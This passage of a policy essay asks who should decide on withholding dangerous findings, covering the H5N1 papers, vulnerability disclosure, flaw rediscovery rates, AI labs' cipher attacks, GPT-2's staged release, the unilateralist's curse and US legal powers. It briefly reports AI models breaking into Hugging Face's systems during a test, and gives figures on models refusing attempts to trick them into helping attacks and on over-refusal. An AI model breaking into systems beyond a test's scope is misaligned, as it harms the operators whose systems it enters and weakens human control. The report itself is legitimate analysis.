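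By 2000, the US government had dropped most of its limits on exporting commercial encryption. Foreign firms could write the same software, programmers could post it online, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had challenged the rules in court as a restriction on speech. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, says the government "tried and ultimately failed" to impose these controls. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak ciphers designed to meet the export limits, which programmers had never removed. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, fears that new limits on using AI for cryptography could give the NSA the control over academic research that it failed to win in the earlier disputes.

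### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, two laboratories submitted papers on how they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands submitted to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin to *Nature*. The natural virus rarely passes from person to person but often kills the people it infects. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that some scientists thought the true death rate was much lower because nobody counted mild cases.

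The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which it had created after the anthrax attacks of 2001, for advice. Members had security clearances, which most scientists lack and which can matter a great deal when judging the risks of publishing. Scientists who had published a way to make mousepox deadlier some years earlier did not have access to what the government knew about the spread of smallpox, a related virus to which the same technique might apply.

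In December 2011, all 23 board members recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments, and that only researchers with a need to know receive the rest. They judged that full publication would do more harm than good. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they worried mainly about a deliberate attack and less about accidents in other laboratories. The board had no power to block publication, but *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that both journals agreed to its recommendations. *Science* first wanted a written government plan for getting the missing parts to every responsible scientist who asked. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this type of experiment for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for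 Research Using Pathogens*.

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February, the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Afterwards, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The authors revised their papers, and the American board met again at the end of March. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

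NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not soon help an attacker. It also thought that knowing the mutations might help health workers watch for them in birds and people, and that other countries might stop sharing data if the United States held back information useful for public health.

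The six dissenters read the same paper and concluded that Fouchier's virus seemed to spread through the air and to be as lethal as the strain it came from. They also doubted the benefits. Viruses in nature might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing surveillance could not detect a fast-spreading strain before it escaped. The two sides disagreed mostly about biology and how soon the benefits would arrive. Both opposed publishing any further details that would let someone build a virus that was both lethal and airborne.

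Another reason for the reversal was practical. The board had recommended a kind of staged release, but Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction could not be made to work because there was no international system for getting the details to those who needed them, and no agency would take on the job. In its March report, the board again called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who have a legitimate need for them.

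In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced that he and the health secretary accepted the new advice, and noted that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the details had stayed out of print for about half a year. The main idea, that this virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals, had been public since 2011. No attack using either paper has come to light, but that is weak evidence that the majority was right, because the minority was warning about a rare event.

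The board also complained that it had seen the work too late. Once a manuscript exists, it is hard to control who reads it. That same March, the White House issued a policy requiring agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins when they fund it, before there are any results to keep secret. In one survey of 3,444 research summaries, only 2.9 per cent needed a closer look, which suggests that such reviews are less of a burden than critics feared.

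### Flaws the government keeps for itself

Unlike the bird flu board, which advised on other people's discoveries, American agencies using the Vulnerabilities Equities Process decide what to do with software flaws they have found or bought themselves. Most of these are zero-day flaws, for which no repair is available. If an agency tells the manufacturer, the software becomes safer for everyone, but the agency eventually loses a way into its targets' computers.

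The process began as an internal policy in 2010, and the public saw a censored version only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for it. In November 2017 the White House published a charter, under which a board of ten departments and agencies decides whether to disclose each flaw, by majority vote if its members cannot agree. The members include Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the Central Intelligence Agency, and the NSA runs the secretariat. They consider how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage that would do, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying and police work, and the effects on American companies and foreign relations. The board reviews each year any flaw it has kept secret.

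This is a public rule, and departments with different interests help apply it. But every member belongs to the executive branch, the charter exempts some flaws that agencies obtain under agreements with partners, and outsiders cannot appeal. Because the process is presidential policy, a president can change it alone. A 2017 bill to put it into law did not pass.

The government has published few results. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but did not say how long it had used them first. According to a later government report, agencies disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. The report omitted the number they kept, so outsiders can't tell whether they disclosed most of the flaws or a small fraction. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris complain that outsiders know almost nothing systematic about the number or type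 of flaws the government holds.

Others doubt that any committee could do the job well. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cites the security specialists Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who think the process is "ill-equipped" for questions that mix technical and operational problems. The article adds that if others rarely find the same flaws as the NSA, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them. On this view, the policy depends on how often others find the same flaws, which nobody had measured properly before 2017.

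Secrets can also be stolen. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One of them exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and in May 2017 attackers used it in the WannaCry worm, which shut down computers in British hospitals. The American government later identified the attackers as North Korean. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the attack, but many users had not installed it. Herr and colleagues point out that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the leak, a rediscovery rate of 20 per cent, but they warn against relying on that figure because five flaws are a tiny sample of an unknown stock.

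### Two measurements of rediscovery

The study most favourable to those who keep flaws secret is *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Ablon and Bogart obtained rare access to records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private organisation had collected between 2002 and 2016. They call the organisation BUSBY to hide its identity. They then checked which of the underlying flaws outsiders had since found and made public.

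To estimate the yearly rate, Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the stock every 12 months and removes any flaws that others have disclosed. The median share removed each year was 5.76 per cent. With a 90-day interval it was 0.87 per cent, and over the full 14 years about 40 per cent. They note that people can support almost any position on secrecy by quoting one of these figures without its time interval.

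Herr and colleagues collected 2,679 serious flaws that people had reported to the makers of three large products and one encryption library, and counted how often two separate parties had reported the same flaw. The rate was 12.7 per cent overall, 10.8 per cent for Google's Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android phones. An abstract of the first version, published by the Belfer Center in July 2017, had given 15 to 20 per cent a year. The researchers lowered the figures in October after finding that some of Chrome's apparent duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

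Much of the remaining gap comes from what each study counted. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws that were useful for breaking into systems, and often found them by studying code by hand. The reports to Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, came from many people searching the same popular products, some of them for rewards and with similar automatic tools. This overlap made them more likely to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart also compared a private stock with public disclosures, while Herr and colleagues compared reports that any two people made to the software's maker.

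Both methods miss cases. In the RAND data, a flaw that a foreign intelligence service finds and keeps secret looks the same as one that nobody else has found. Herr and colleagues can see a second discovery only between the first report and the repair, because there is little reason to report a flaw after it has been repaired. One case missing from the records is the second discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library in their sample. Heartbleed went unnoticed for years until Google and a Finnish company found it within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them. Both figures therefore probably underestimate how often someone else finds the same flaw. Neither measures how often a hostile service finds the flaws a government has kept secret, which is what that government most needs to know.

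### From yearly rates to lifetimes

A yearly rate can be turned into a typical lifetime. If others rediscover a share *r* of secret flaws each year, and the rate stays constant, the share still secret after *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. Half are gone when this equals 0.5, so the median lifetime is

*t* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − *r*)

This gives 11.8 years for *r* = 0.057 and 3.1 years for *r* = 0.20. The table uses the same formula to show how many flaws others would rediscover while a repair was under way.

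| Rediscovered per year | Median lifetime | Rediscovered within 90 days | Within 2 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 11.8 years | 1% | 11% | 44% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, all products) | 5.1 years | 3% | 24% | 74% |
| 20% (close to their Android figure) | 3.1 years | 5% | 36% | 89% |

An open-source project may repair a flaw in as little as a week, and many researchers give a manufacturer about 90 days before they publish. On these figures, keeping the flaw secret for that long is fairly safe. But users then often take months or longer to install the repair. If water pumps take two years to fix, the chance that someone else finds the flaw during that time is between one in nine and about one in three.

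Ciphers take much longer to replace. In 1982 the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030, while some of its older machines dated from shortly after the Second World War. Over a ten-year replacement, even the lowest rediscovery rate gives close to a 50% chance that someone else will find the same weakness. Neither study tested whether weaknesses in ciphers are rediscovered as often as flaws in software, but if they are, secrecy can probably protect only part of such a transition.

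The risk also grows with the number of flaws an agency holds. With a rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent, an agency holding 100 flaws should expect others to find about six of them every year, and each could affect millions of people.

The constant rate is a simplification, and both studies contain evidence against relying on it. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. After three months, 20.2 per cent of the Android flaws had been rediscovered, four times what the table predicts for 90 days. Flaws that are easy to find are rediscovered quickly, and those that survive the first months probably last longer than the average suggests. A holder who has just found a flaw cannot easily tell which kind it is. Ablon and Bogart tested whether features such as the type of flaw or the operating system predicted a long life, and found no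 statistically significant predictors.

The RAND study also tracked individual exploits over time and found a median survival of 5.07 years, less than half the 12 years that its yearly rate implies. A quarter lasted about 18 months or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The difference comes at least partly from the sample. This analysis covered only 127 of the 207 exploits. It excluded those whose flaws had disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, those in abandoned software and those of uncertain status. Outsiders had disclosed a larger share of the flaws that remained. The yearly figure is also a median, so it gives little weight to years in which outsiders found many flaws at once. For a flaw that stays in current software, five years is probably the better guide, and it happens to match the median lifetime that Herr and colleagues' overall rate implies.

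### Secrets that two groups found

Deep mathematical ideas can also stay secret only briefly. In January 1970, James Ellis at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out that public-key cryptography was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. GCHQ kept both secret. Diffie and Hellman published the same idea in 1976, and Rivest, Adleman and Adi Shamir published a system very close to Cocks's in 1977. The idea stayed secret for six years and the method for about four, although only a handful of people outside government were working on such problems.

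GCHQ's earlier discovery of public-key cryptography stayed secret until 1997, so for two decades after the idea became public, outsiders had no way to know they had rediscovered it. Britain's experience suggests that if the NSA had managed to suppress Hellman's papers, it would have delayed the idea at most until the next capable mathematician thought of it.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer, about 16 years. This attack works out a cipher's key from the way small differences in the input change the output. IBM's team knew about it by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the method secret and did not explain the design, because doing so would have revealed the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, and one of IBM's designers confirmed the story in 1994. The secrecy made DES users safer, since their cipher already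 resisted the attack, but other designers who did not know about it produced ciphers that were vulnerable.

These cases exclude secrets that have never come out, so they probably make secrecy look weaker than it is. But they show that a government can be years ahead without knowing how long its lead will last.

### When several AI labs can run the same search

All of these figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. Several companies now have models that can look for flaws, and each company can run thousands of copies. Suppose, for illustration, that four labs each have a 20 per cent chance per year of finding a particular flaw. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. The median time the flaw stays secret falls from 3.1 years with one lab to about nine months with four.

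The labs train their models on much of the same published material, and their staff know the same open problems, so they will tend to find and miss the same flaws. If one company's model has just found a flaw, that is evidence that a rival's model can find it too once it is equally capable. The flaw may then stay secret for about as long as the rival takes to catch up and ask its model the same question.

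That could be soon. An anonymous source quoted in the Reuters report mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap between open and closed models at under a year. Both figures concern general ability, not codebreaking, but they suggest a lag of months, whereas the RAND figures were in years. Castro adds that OpenAI and Anthropic independently made the cryptographic findings they announced in December 2026, though he does not say whether any of the weaknesses were the same. Anthropic's attack on HAWK also showed that the search need not cost much.

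A lead in released models can also be misleading. A company that is behind overall may have put more effort into cryptography, and a laboratory that keeps its best model private may be ahead without anyone knowing. The holder of a secret cannot see either of these, so it cannot safely assume that the secret will last at least as long as the gap between released models.

Announcing that a secret exists can shorten its life further. Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that an experienced colleague can find a flaw from just a hint that it exists in a particular piece of code, and that many researchers start looking wherever someone has found one. A lab with a capable model could respond to such a hint within hours.

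Companies can stop their models from answering questions about breaking ciphers, which makes it harder for customers to rediscover an attack but doesn't slow a rival with its own model. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Reuters, expects foreign companies to do any research that Americans are barred from doing, and says that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". If he is right, a government that keeps a cipher attack for its own use may hold its lead for only months, while the cipher's users may need years to replace it.

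## Should AI companies decide what to withhold?

When a secret may last only months, there is little time to decide what to do with it, and the company that made the discovery usually decides first. OpenAI and Anthropic have both withheld models, or some of their models' capabilities, because these might help attackers, and in each case the company chose the terms itself.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

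A company can keep a training method as a trade secret without explaining why. The largest developers have published safety policies for abilities that could help an attacker. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI wrote the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

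Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders can read and criticise the policy and the reports, which makes them better than decisions made without explanation. But a public principle also has to bind whoever decides, and this policy binds Anthropic only loosely because the company can rewrite it. By April 2026 it was in its third version.

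Companies also run trusted-user programmes, in which they decide who may use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one model sold under two names. The general public gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while organisations that Anthropic has vetted get Mythos 5.2. Security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to check for misuse.

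### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI first tried staged release in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text. It published a paper, some of the code and a small version with 117 million weights. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news and abusive posts.

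Its staff told Shevlane in interviews that they had other reasons too. They wanted researchers to get used to withholding things before models became much more dangerous. They also knew that Google was working on similar models and wanted to shape the discussion before Google published.

Outsiders had little say. OpenAI briefed a few journalists before most scientists could try the model, which annoyed many researchers. It later named four outside groups to study the larger versions, covering disinformation, extremist use, bias and the detection of machine-written text, but OpenAI had to approve each project. That April, one of its policy staff worried that the company had far too little research to make good decisions about release.

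Other people soon built their own versions. In May 2019, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model designed to write and detect fake news. They published the training code but gave the largest generator only to researchers who emailed them. In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, said he had copied GPT-2 using about $43,000 worth of free computing from Google and planned to post it online. OpenAI's policy chief called him and explained the possible misuses, but Leahy still leaned towards release. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself probably wasn't very dangerous, but that labs needed to be able to take their time over release without being mocked for it. Leahy changed his mind, and his copy also turned out to be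 much weaker than he had thought.

In August, two graduate students at Brown University posted a model roughly equal to the largest GPT-2, and in September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one. OpenAI released its own largest version in November. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's staged release delayed attackers' access to such a model by four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. Several companies cooperated, including AI21 Labs, which thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger but followed its schedule out of respect.

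OpenAI reported in November that the feared wave of machine-written disinformation had not appeared, although copies of GPT-2 had been online for about three months. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, though nobody could have known that in February. Secrecy also encouraged some of the copying, since the Grover team and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get the access they needed to study GPT-2.

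### Four views of what scientists owe society

OpenAI's plan assumed that research can hurt society directly and that scientists should limit the damage by choosing what to release and when. Shevlane found four views among AI researchers that conflicted with these assumptions.

Some AI developers saw themselves as producers of knowledge, which they thought nearly always benefits society. Shevlane objects that a trained model is also a tool. Publishing its parameters, a huge array of numbers that even its makers can't interpret, teaches people little but lets them use the model.

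Others thought scientists were powerless and that society determines what a technology does. One professor pointed out that you can stab someone in the eye with a pen. Researchers at Salesforce made a more careful version of this argument. They estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting a comparable model to a new task cost about $3, and concluded that the important decisions are made after release by the many people who adapt a model. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from similar figures, arguing that if training is expensive and adapting is cheap, the developer has a great deal of influence before release and almost none afterwards. The second argument is stronger as long as few others can afford the training, but for GPT-2 that was not the case for long.

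A third group saw the public as a threat to science. They worried that alarming headlines would cause a backlash and a loss of funding, and they accused OpenAI of stirring up excitement to attract investors.

The fourth view is that society should take part in the decision. Salesforce claimed to have done this by consulting the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. Shevlane found that Salesforce had spoken only to the organisation's staff, who supplied a list of questions and did not recommend release. Salesforce answered the questions privately, refused to show Shevlane the answers and had the staff sign non-disclosure agreements. A company does not gain the public's consent by choosing its own advisers and hiding what they discussed.

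OpenAI had much firmer control over GPT-3, released in 2020, than over GPT-2. Training it took more than 100 times as much computing, so students with borrowed machines could not reproduce it. OpenAI kept the weights and let people use the model only through its own servers, where it could monitor users and cut off their access.

### The limited release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Its staff had begun using an early version on 24 February and found that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Under the terms Anthropic set out in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, partners that maintain important software could use the model, but only for cybersecurity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview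 with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) called this an unusual move.

The partners joined through Project Glasswing. One way to reach the model was through Amazon's cloud service, which admitted only organisations on an approved list. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software came first, because hundreds of millions of people depend on their work. This order is sensible because when maintainers repair a widely used program, everyone who installs the repair benefits. But a water company with its own unusual software gets no help unless somebody puts it on the list. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries.

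Anthropic's decision is the best-known case of a company withholding a model for safety, but a footnote in the system card says it did not stem from the company's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The decision may well have been right, but nothing in the policy would have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model generally. Anthropic still published the system card, its first for a model it was not selling generally, so the public at least knew what the company was withholding and why.

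### Publishing the attacks on HAWK and AES

In July 2026, Anthropic decided to publish two attacks that Mythos Preview had found. The first, on the signature scheme HAWK, exploits a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure HAWK relies on. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find it. Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore the lost security, but small keys were one of the scheme's main attractions.

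The second attack was on a weakened form of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of its type. The standard version with the shortest key scrambles data in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. The model found a way to attack 7 rounds 200 to 800 times faster than before. An attacker would still need to have 2¹⁰⁵ (about 4 × 10³¹) messages of their choosing encrypted under one secret key, which is impossible in practice.

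Anthropic judged publication safe because neither result affected any system in use. The full AES has three more rounds than the version the model attacked, and HAWK was an entry in a contest held to find weaknesses in schemes before anyone adopted them. Secrecy would also have achieved little, because the HAWK attack mostly combined tools that specialists already knew.

The two attacks also show the limits of a company's expertise. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a small version of the scheme. The AES attack is too large to run, so people have to check the reasoning. The model developed it in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They weren't cryptographers and had to learn much of the subject first. A company may be the first to know about findings like these without being the best judge of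 them, and it has to share the secret to consult outside experts.

Anthropic held back the details of several other attacks because it was still working to understand them. One breaks 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. None of these attacks broke a full cipher, so the company had not yet had to choose between people who would benefit from publication and those whom publication would endanger.

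### Astra's two kinds of user

OpenAI faced that choice with Astra, whose abilities did threaten systems in use. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach that level. In one test, Astra found and used two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. OpenAI said it was reporting both to V8's maintainers. It also described unknown flaws that Astra had found in a well-defended browser and an operating system, but did not say in that announcement whether it had reported those.

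Two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release. After the first small group of testers, other defenders were to get the advanced cybersecurity abilities through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals and on other systems that monitor for misuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, while an earlier model refused 59 per cent. The other systems would have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent.

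Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when Astra's safeguards flag legitimate work by mistake, ChatGPT users may have to review the action, but tasks stop in software that connects to Astra directly. The testers with full access include the US government and companies responsible for critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the group includes the hospitals and utilities most at risk or consists mostly of OpenAI's best customers.

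### Knowledge, speed and independence

The best argument for letting companies decide is that nobody else can do it in time. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after reaching its conclusion. By contrast, the argument over the bird flu papers kept their details out of print for about half a year. Companies can also enforce a decision. Shevlane found that corporate labs could review papers before publication and tell their employees to hold them back, which university departments had little power to do.

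A company that is allowed to withhold whatever it considers harmful can keep dangerous work secret, but it can just as easily withhold criticism that would harm the company. In 2020, Google's internal reviewers asked Timnit Gebru, a researcher there, to hold back a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper did not meet its academic standards. Gebru left the company, and many outsiders suspected that Google wanted to suppress the subject.

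Companies are also independent of the state. An intelligence service may want to keep a flaw for spying, while a company that sells security has a reason to get it repaired, and its foreign customers would be upset to learn that it had left them exposed. But the American companies are less independent than this suggests. Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of the July attacks, and OpenAI made the government one of Astra's first testers. Washington can also compel them, as it did with the June 2026 export order that interrupted access to Mythos 5. If a company quietly shares its findings with one government and then decides what everyone else may know, the public can't rely on the company to be independent or the state to be accountable.

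### Selling the danger and the defence

The most obvious objection is that the companies have a financial interest in the decision. Fortune reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at breaking into computers also advertises its ability to protect them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced the Astra restrictions, and Axios reported that Anthropic could publish its prospectus as early as the following week. Each company therefore had reasons to exaggerate its growth prospects to investors and its caution to regulators.

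Anthropic loosened some of its safeguards that same week, after customers complained that its models refused too often. It said the new versions would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often, and some users' cybersecurity work about 60 per cent less often. The old safeguards may have been badly calibrated and mostly blocked doctors and engineers, or the company may have accepted more risk to keep its customers happy. The published figures fit both explanations because they don't show how many of the interruptions were mistakes.

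Defenders of the companies can reply that these firms have given up a lot to be cautious. Anthropic kept its most capable model off the general market, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. These decisions are good evidence that commercial interest doesn't decide everything, but weaker evidence of how companies will act when they have more to lose from restraint, for example when a rival has just released something better.

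Selective disclosure is a harder objection to answer. Companies publish a great deal about their models, including unflattering test results, but they choose what to test and which results to describe. Anthropic said that the July attacks were the strongest it had found so far, and readers could not check the claim. Trusting a company with a good record may be reasonable, but that record consists mainly of what the company has chosen to reveal.

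The companies also lack a mandate, since nobody elected them to decide which country's banks should get protection first. They can fairly answer that nobody else had a mandate right after the discovery either, and that publishing is also a decision made on other people's behalf. Those points justify a short period of secrecy while the company warns whoever can repair the damage and finds someone with a better claim to decide, but they don't justify years of secrecy, because by then the company has had time to do both.

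### When several companies hold the same secret

So far the argument has assumed that one company decides. If several hold the same secret, the least cautious of them decides for all. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well. They imagine a number of people who can each take some irreversible step, such as publishing a discovery. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and each estimate contains a random error. If publication would in fact be harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is

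*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If five holders each have a 10 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With ten holders it is 65 per cent, even if none of them is reckless or greedy. The effect resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

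Requiring everyone's agreement before anyone publishes produces the opposite error. If a discovery ought to come out and each of the five has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this rule to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. The table gives both errors for the same five holders, assuming their mistakes are independent.

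| Rule for publishing | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a useful finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one holder may publish | 41% | 0.001% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

When each company decides for itself what to withhold, a single release is enough to make the knowledge public. This happened with GPT-2. Most of those who could have released a copy held back, but the Brown students and Salesforce released theirs. If companies instead agreed to publish only together, any one of them could keep a finding secret, and each additional party with a veto would make that more likely. If two companies and a government agency each had a veto, and each independently made the wrong call one time in ten, a useful finding would stay secret 27 per cent of the time.

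A majority vote does far better on both counts, but the figures overstate how well it would work. Voting cancels out random errors but not a shared bias, and AI companies are likely to make the same mistakes because they face similar commercial pressures.

A company can also correct for the curse on its own, by publishing only if the benefits look clearly larger than the harms. The more holders there are, the larger this margin should be. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, in which estimates are typically off by 1, the margin should exceed 0.54 with two holders and 1 with four. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every group, because people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. But a company that has found an attack on a cipher doesn't know how cautious to be, because it doesn't know how many others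 have found the attack, and asking them could give the secret away.

Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss such a case, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them, but Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might have gone differently if it had included outsiders.

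A vote among the AI companies able to publish would leave out the millions of people who depend on the cipher. It would also leave out any company that had decided such research was too dangerous to start, which would tilt the vote towards those who thought it worthwhile. Bostrom and colleagues don't settle who should vote, but they suggest that those holding the knowledge could defer to existing laws where these prevent anyone from acting alone. A law can do this within one country, but the problem returns between countries, because the government with the most favourable view of publication is the most likely to allow it.

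## What may a government lawfully restrict?

When several companies hold the same finding, the least cautious can release it unless a rule binds them all, and governments can make and enforce such a rule. Governments also have a mandate that companies lack, because voters choose them partly for protection and can vote them out. Their intelligence agencies may also know that a hostile state is already attempting what a company's model has just shown to be possible.

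This is a strong case for giving the state some power over dangerous AI knowledge, but a democratic state has only the powers that the law gives it. The United States has no general law against publishing dangerous knowledge, so officials have to rely on several narrower powers, most of which predate concerns about AI. To see how far these powers reach, suppose a company's model finds a practical attack on a cipher that banks use, and the company wants to publish it.

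### Official secrets, born secrets and secret patents

Classification mostly covers the government's own information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, forbids officials to classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. It also lets them classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. A company that found the attack with its own model and money could therefore publish it without breaking the classification rules. This changes if the company was working under a government contract. It is also less clear if officials have briefed the company's staff on related secrets, because the staff must not disclose what they learned in the briefing.

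The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, goes much further, but only for nuclear technology. It restricts "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, including data from private and university research. No official has to mark such data as secret, so lawyers call them "born secret". The act wouldn't apply to the cipher attack, but, at least as worded, it would apply to a new bomb design that an AI model worked out for a user.

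*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the act as a precedent for classifying AI research. It points out that only nine countries are confirmed to have nuclear weapons, with no well-known reports of anyone else having one. But it also notes that building a bomb takes materials that are very hard to get, whereas people can share AI research, and do some of it, on a personal computer. The scarcity of uranium and plutonium may have done more than the secrecy of the physics to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and a new training method doesn't require anything as scarce.

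The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which the patent office used against George Davida's encryption device, covers even private inventors with no government funding. A secrecy order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, up from about 5,100 in 2010, according to patent office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists. However, the act affects only people who apply for patents. A company that wants to publish a cipher attack doesn't need to apply, and probably couldn't patent a piece of mathematics anyway.

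### Export rules and private letters

The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, cover software and technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, unless the person is a lawful permanent resident. A company in California may therefore need a licence to show controlled technology to an Indian engineer working in its office on a visa.

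The regulations generally exempt information that the public can freely obtain. Oddly, this means that emailing the cipher attack to one researcher in India might require a licence, but posting it online for everyone generally would not. The rules can slow the private exchange of a finding but are poorly suited to stopping its publication.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS does not publish these letters. BIS has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. Until it issues one, the public may not know the restriction exists unless the company discloses it.

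So if the company insists on publishing the attack, officials have no obvious power to stop it. They could ask Congress for that power or a judge for an order, but the Constitution would limit what either could do.

### The hydrogen bomb article

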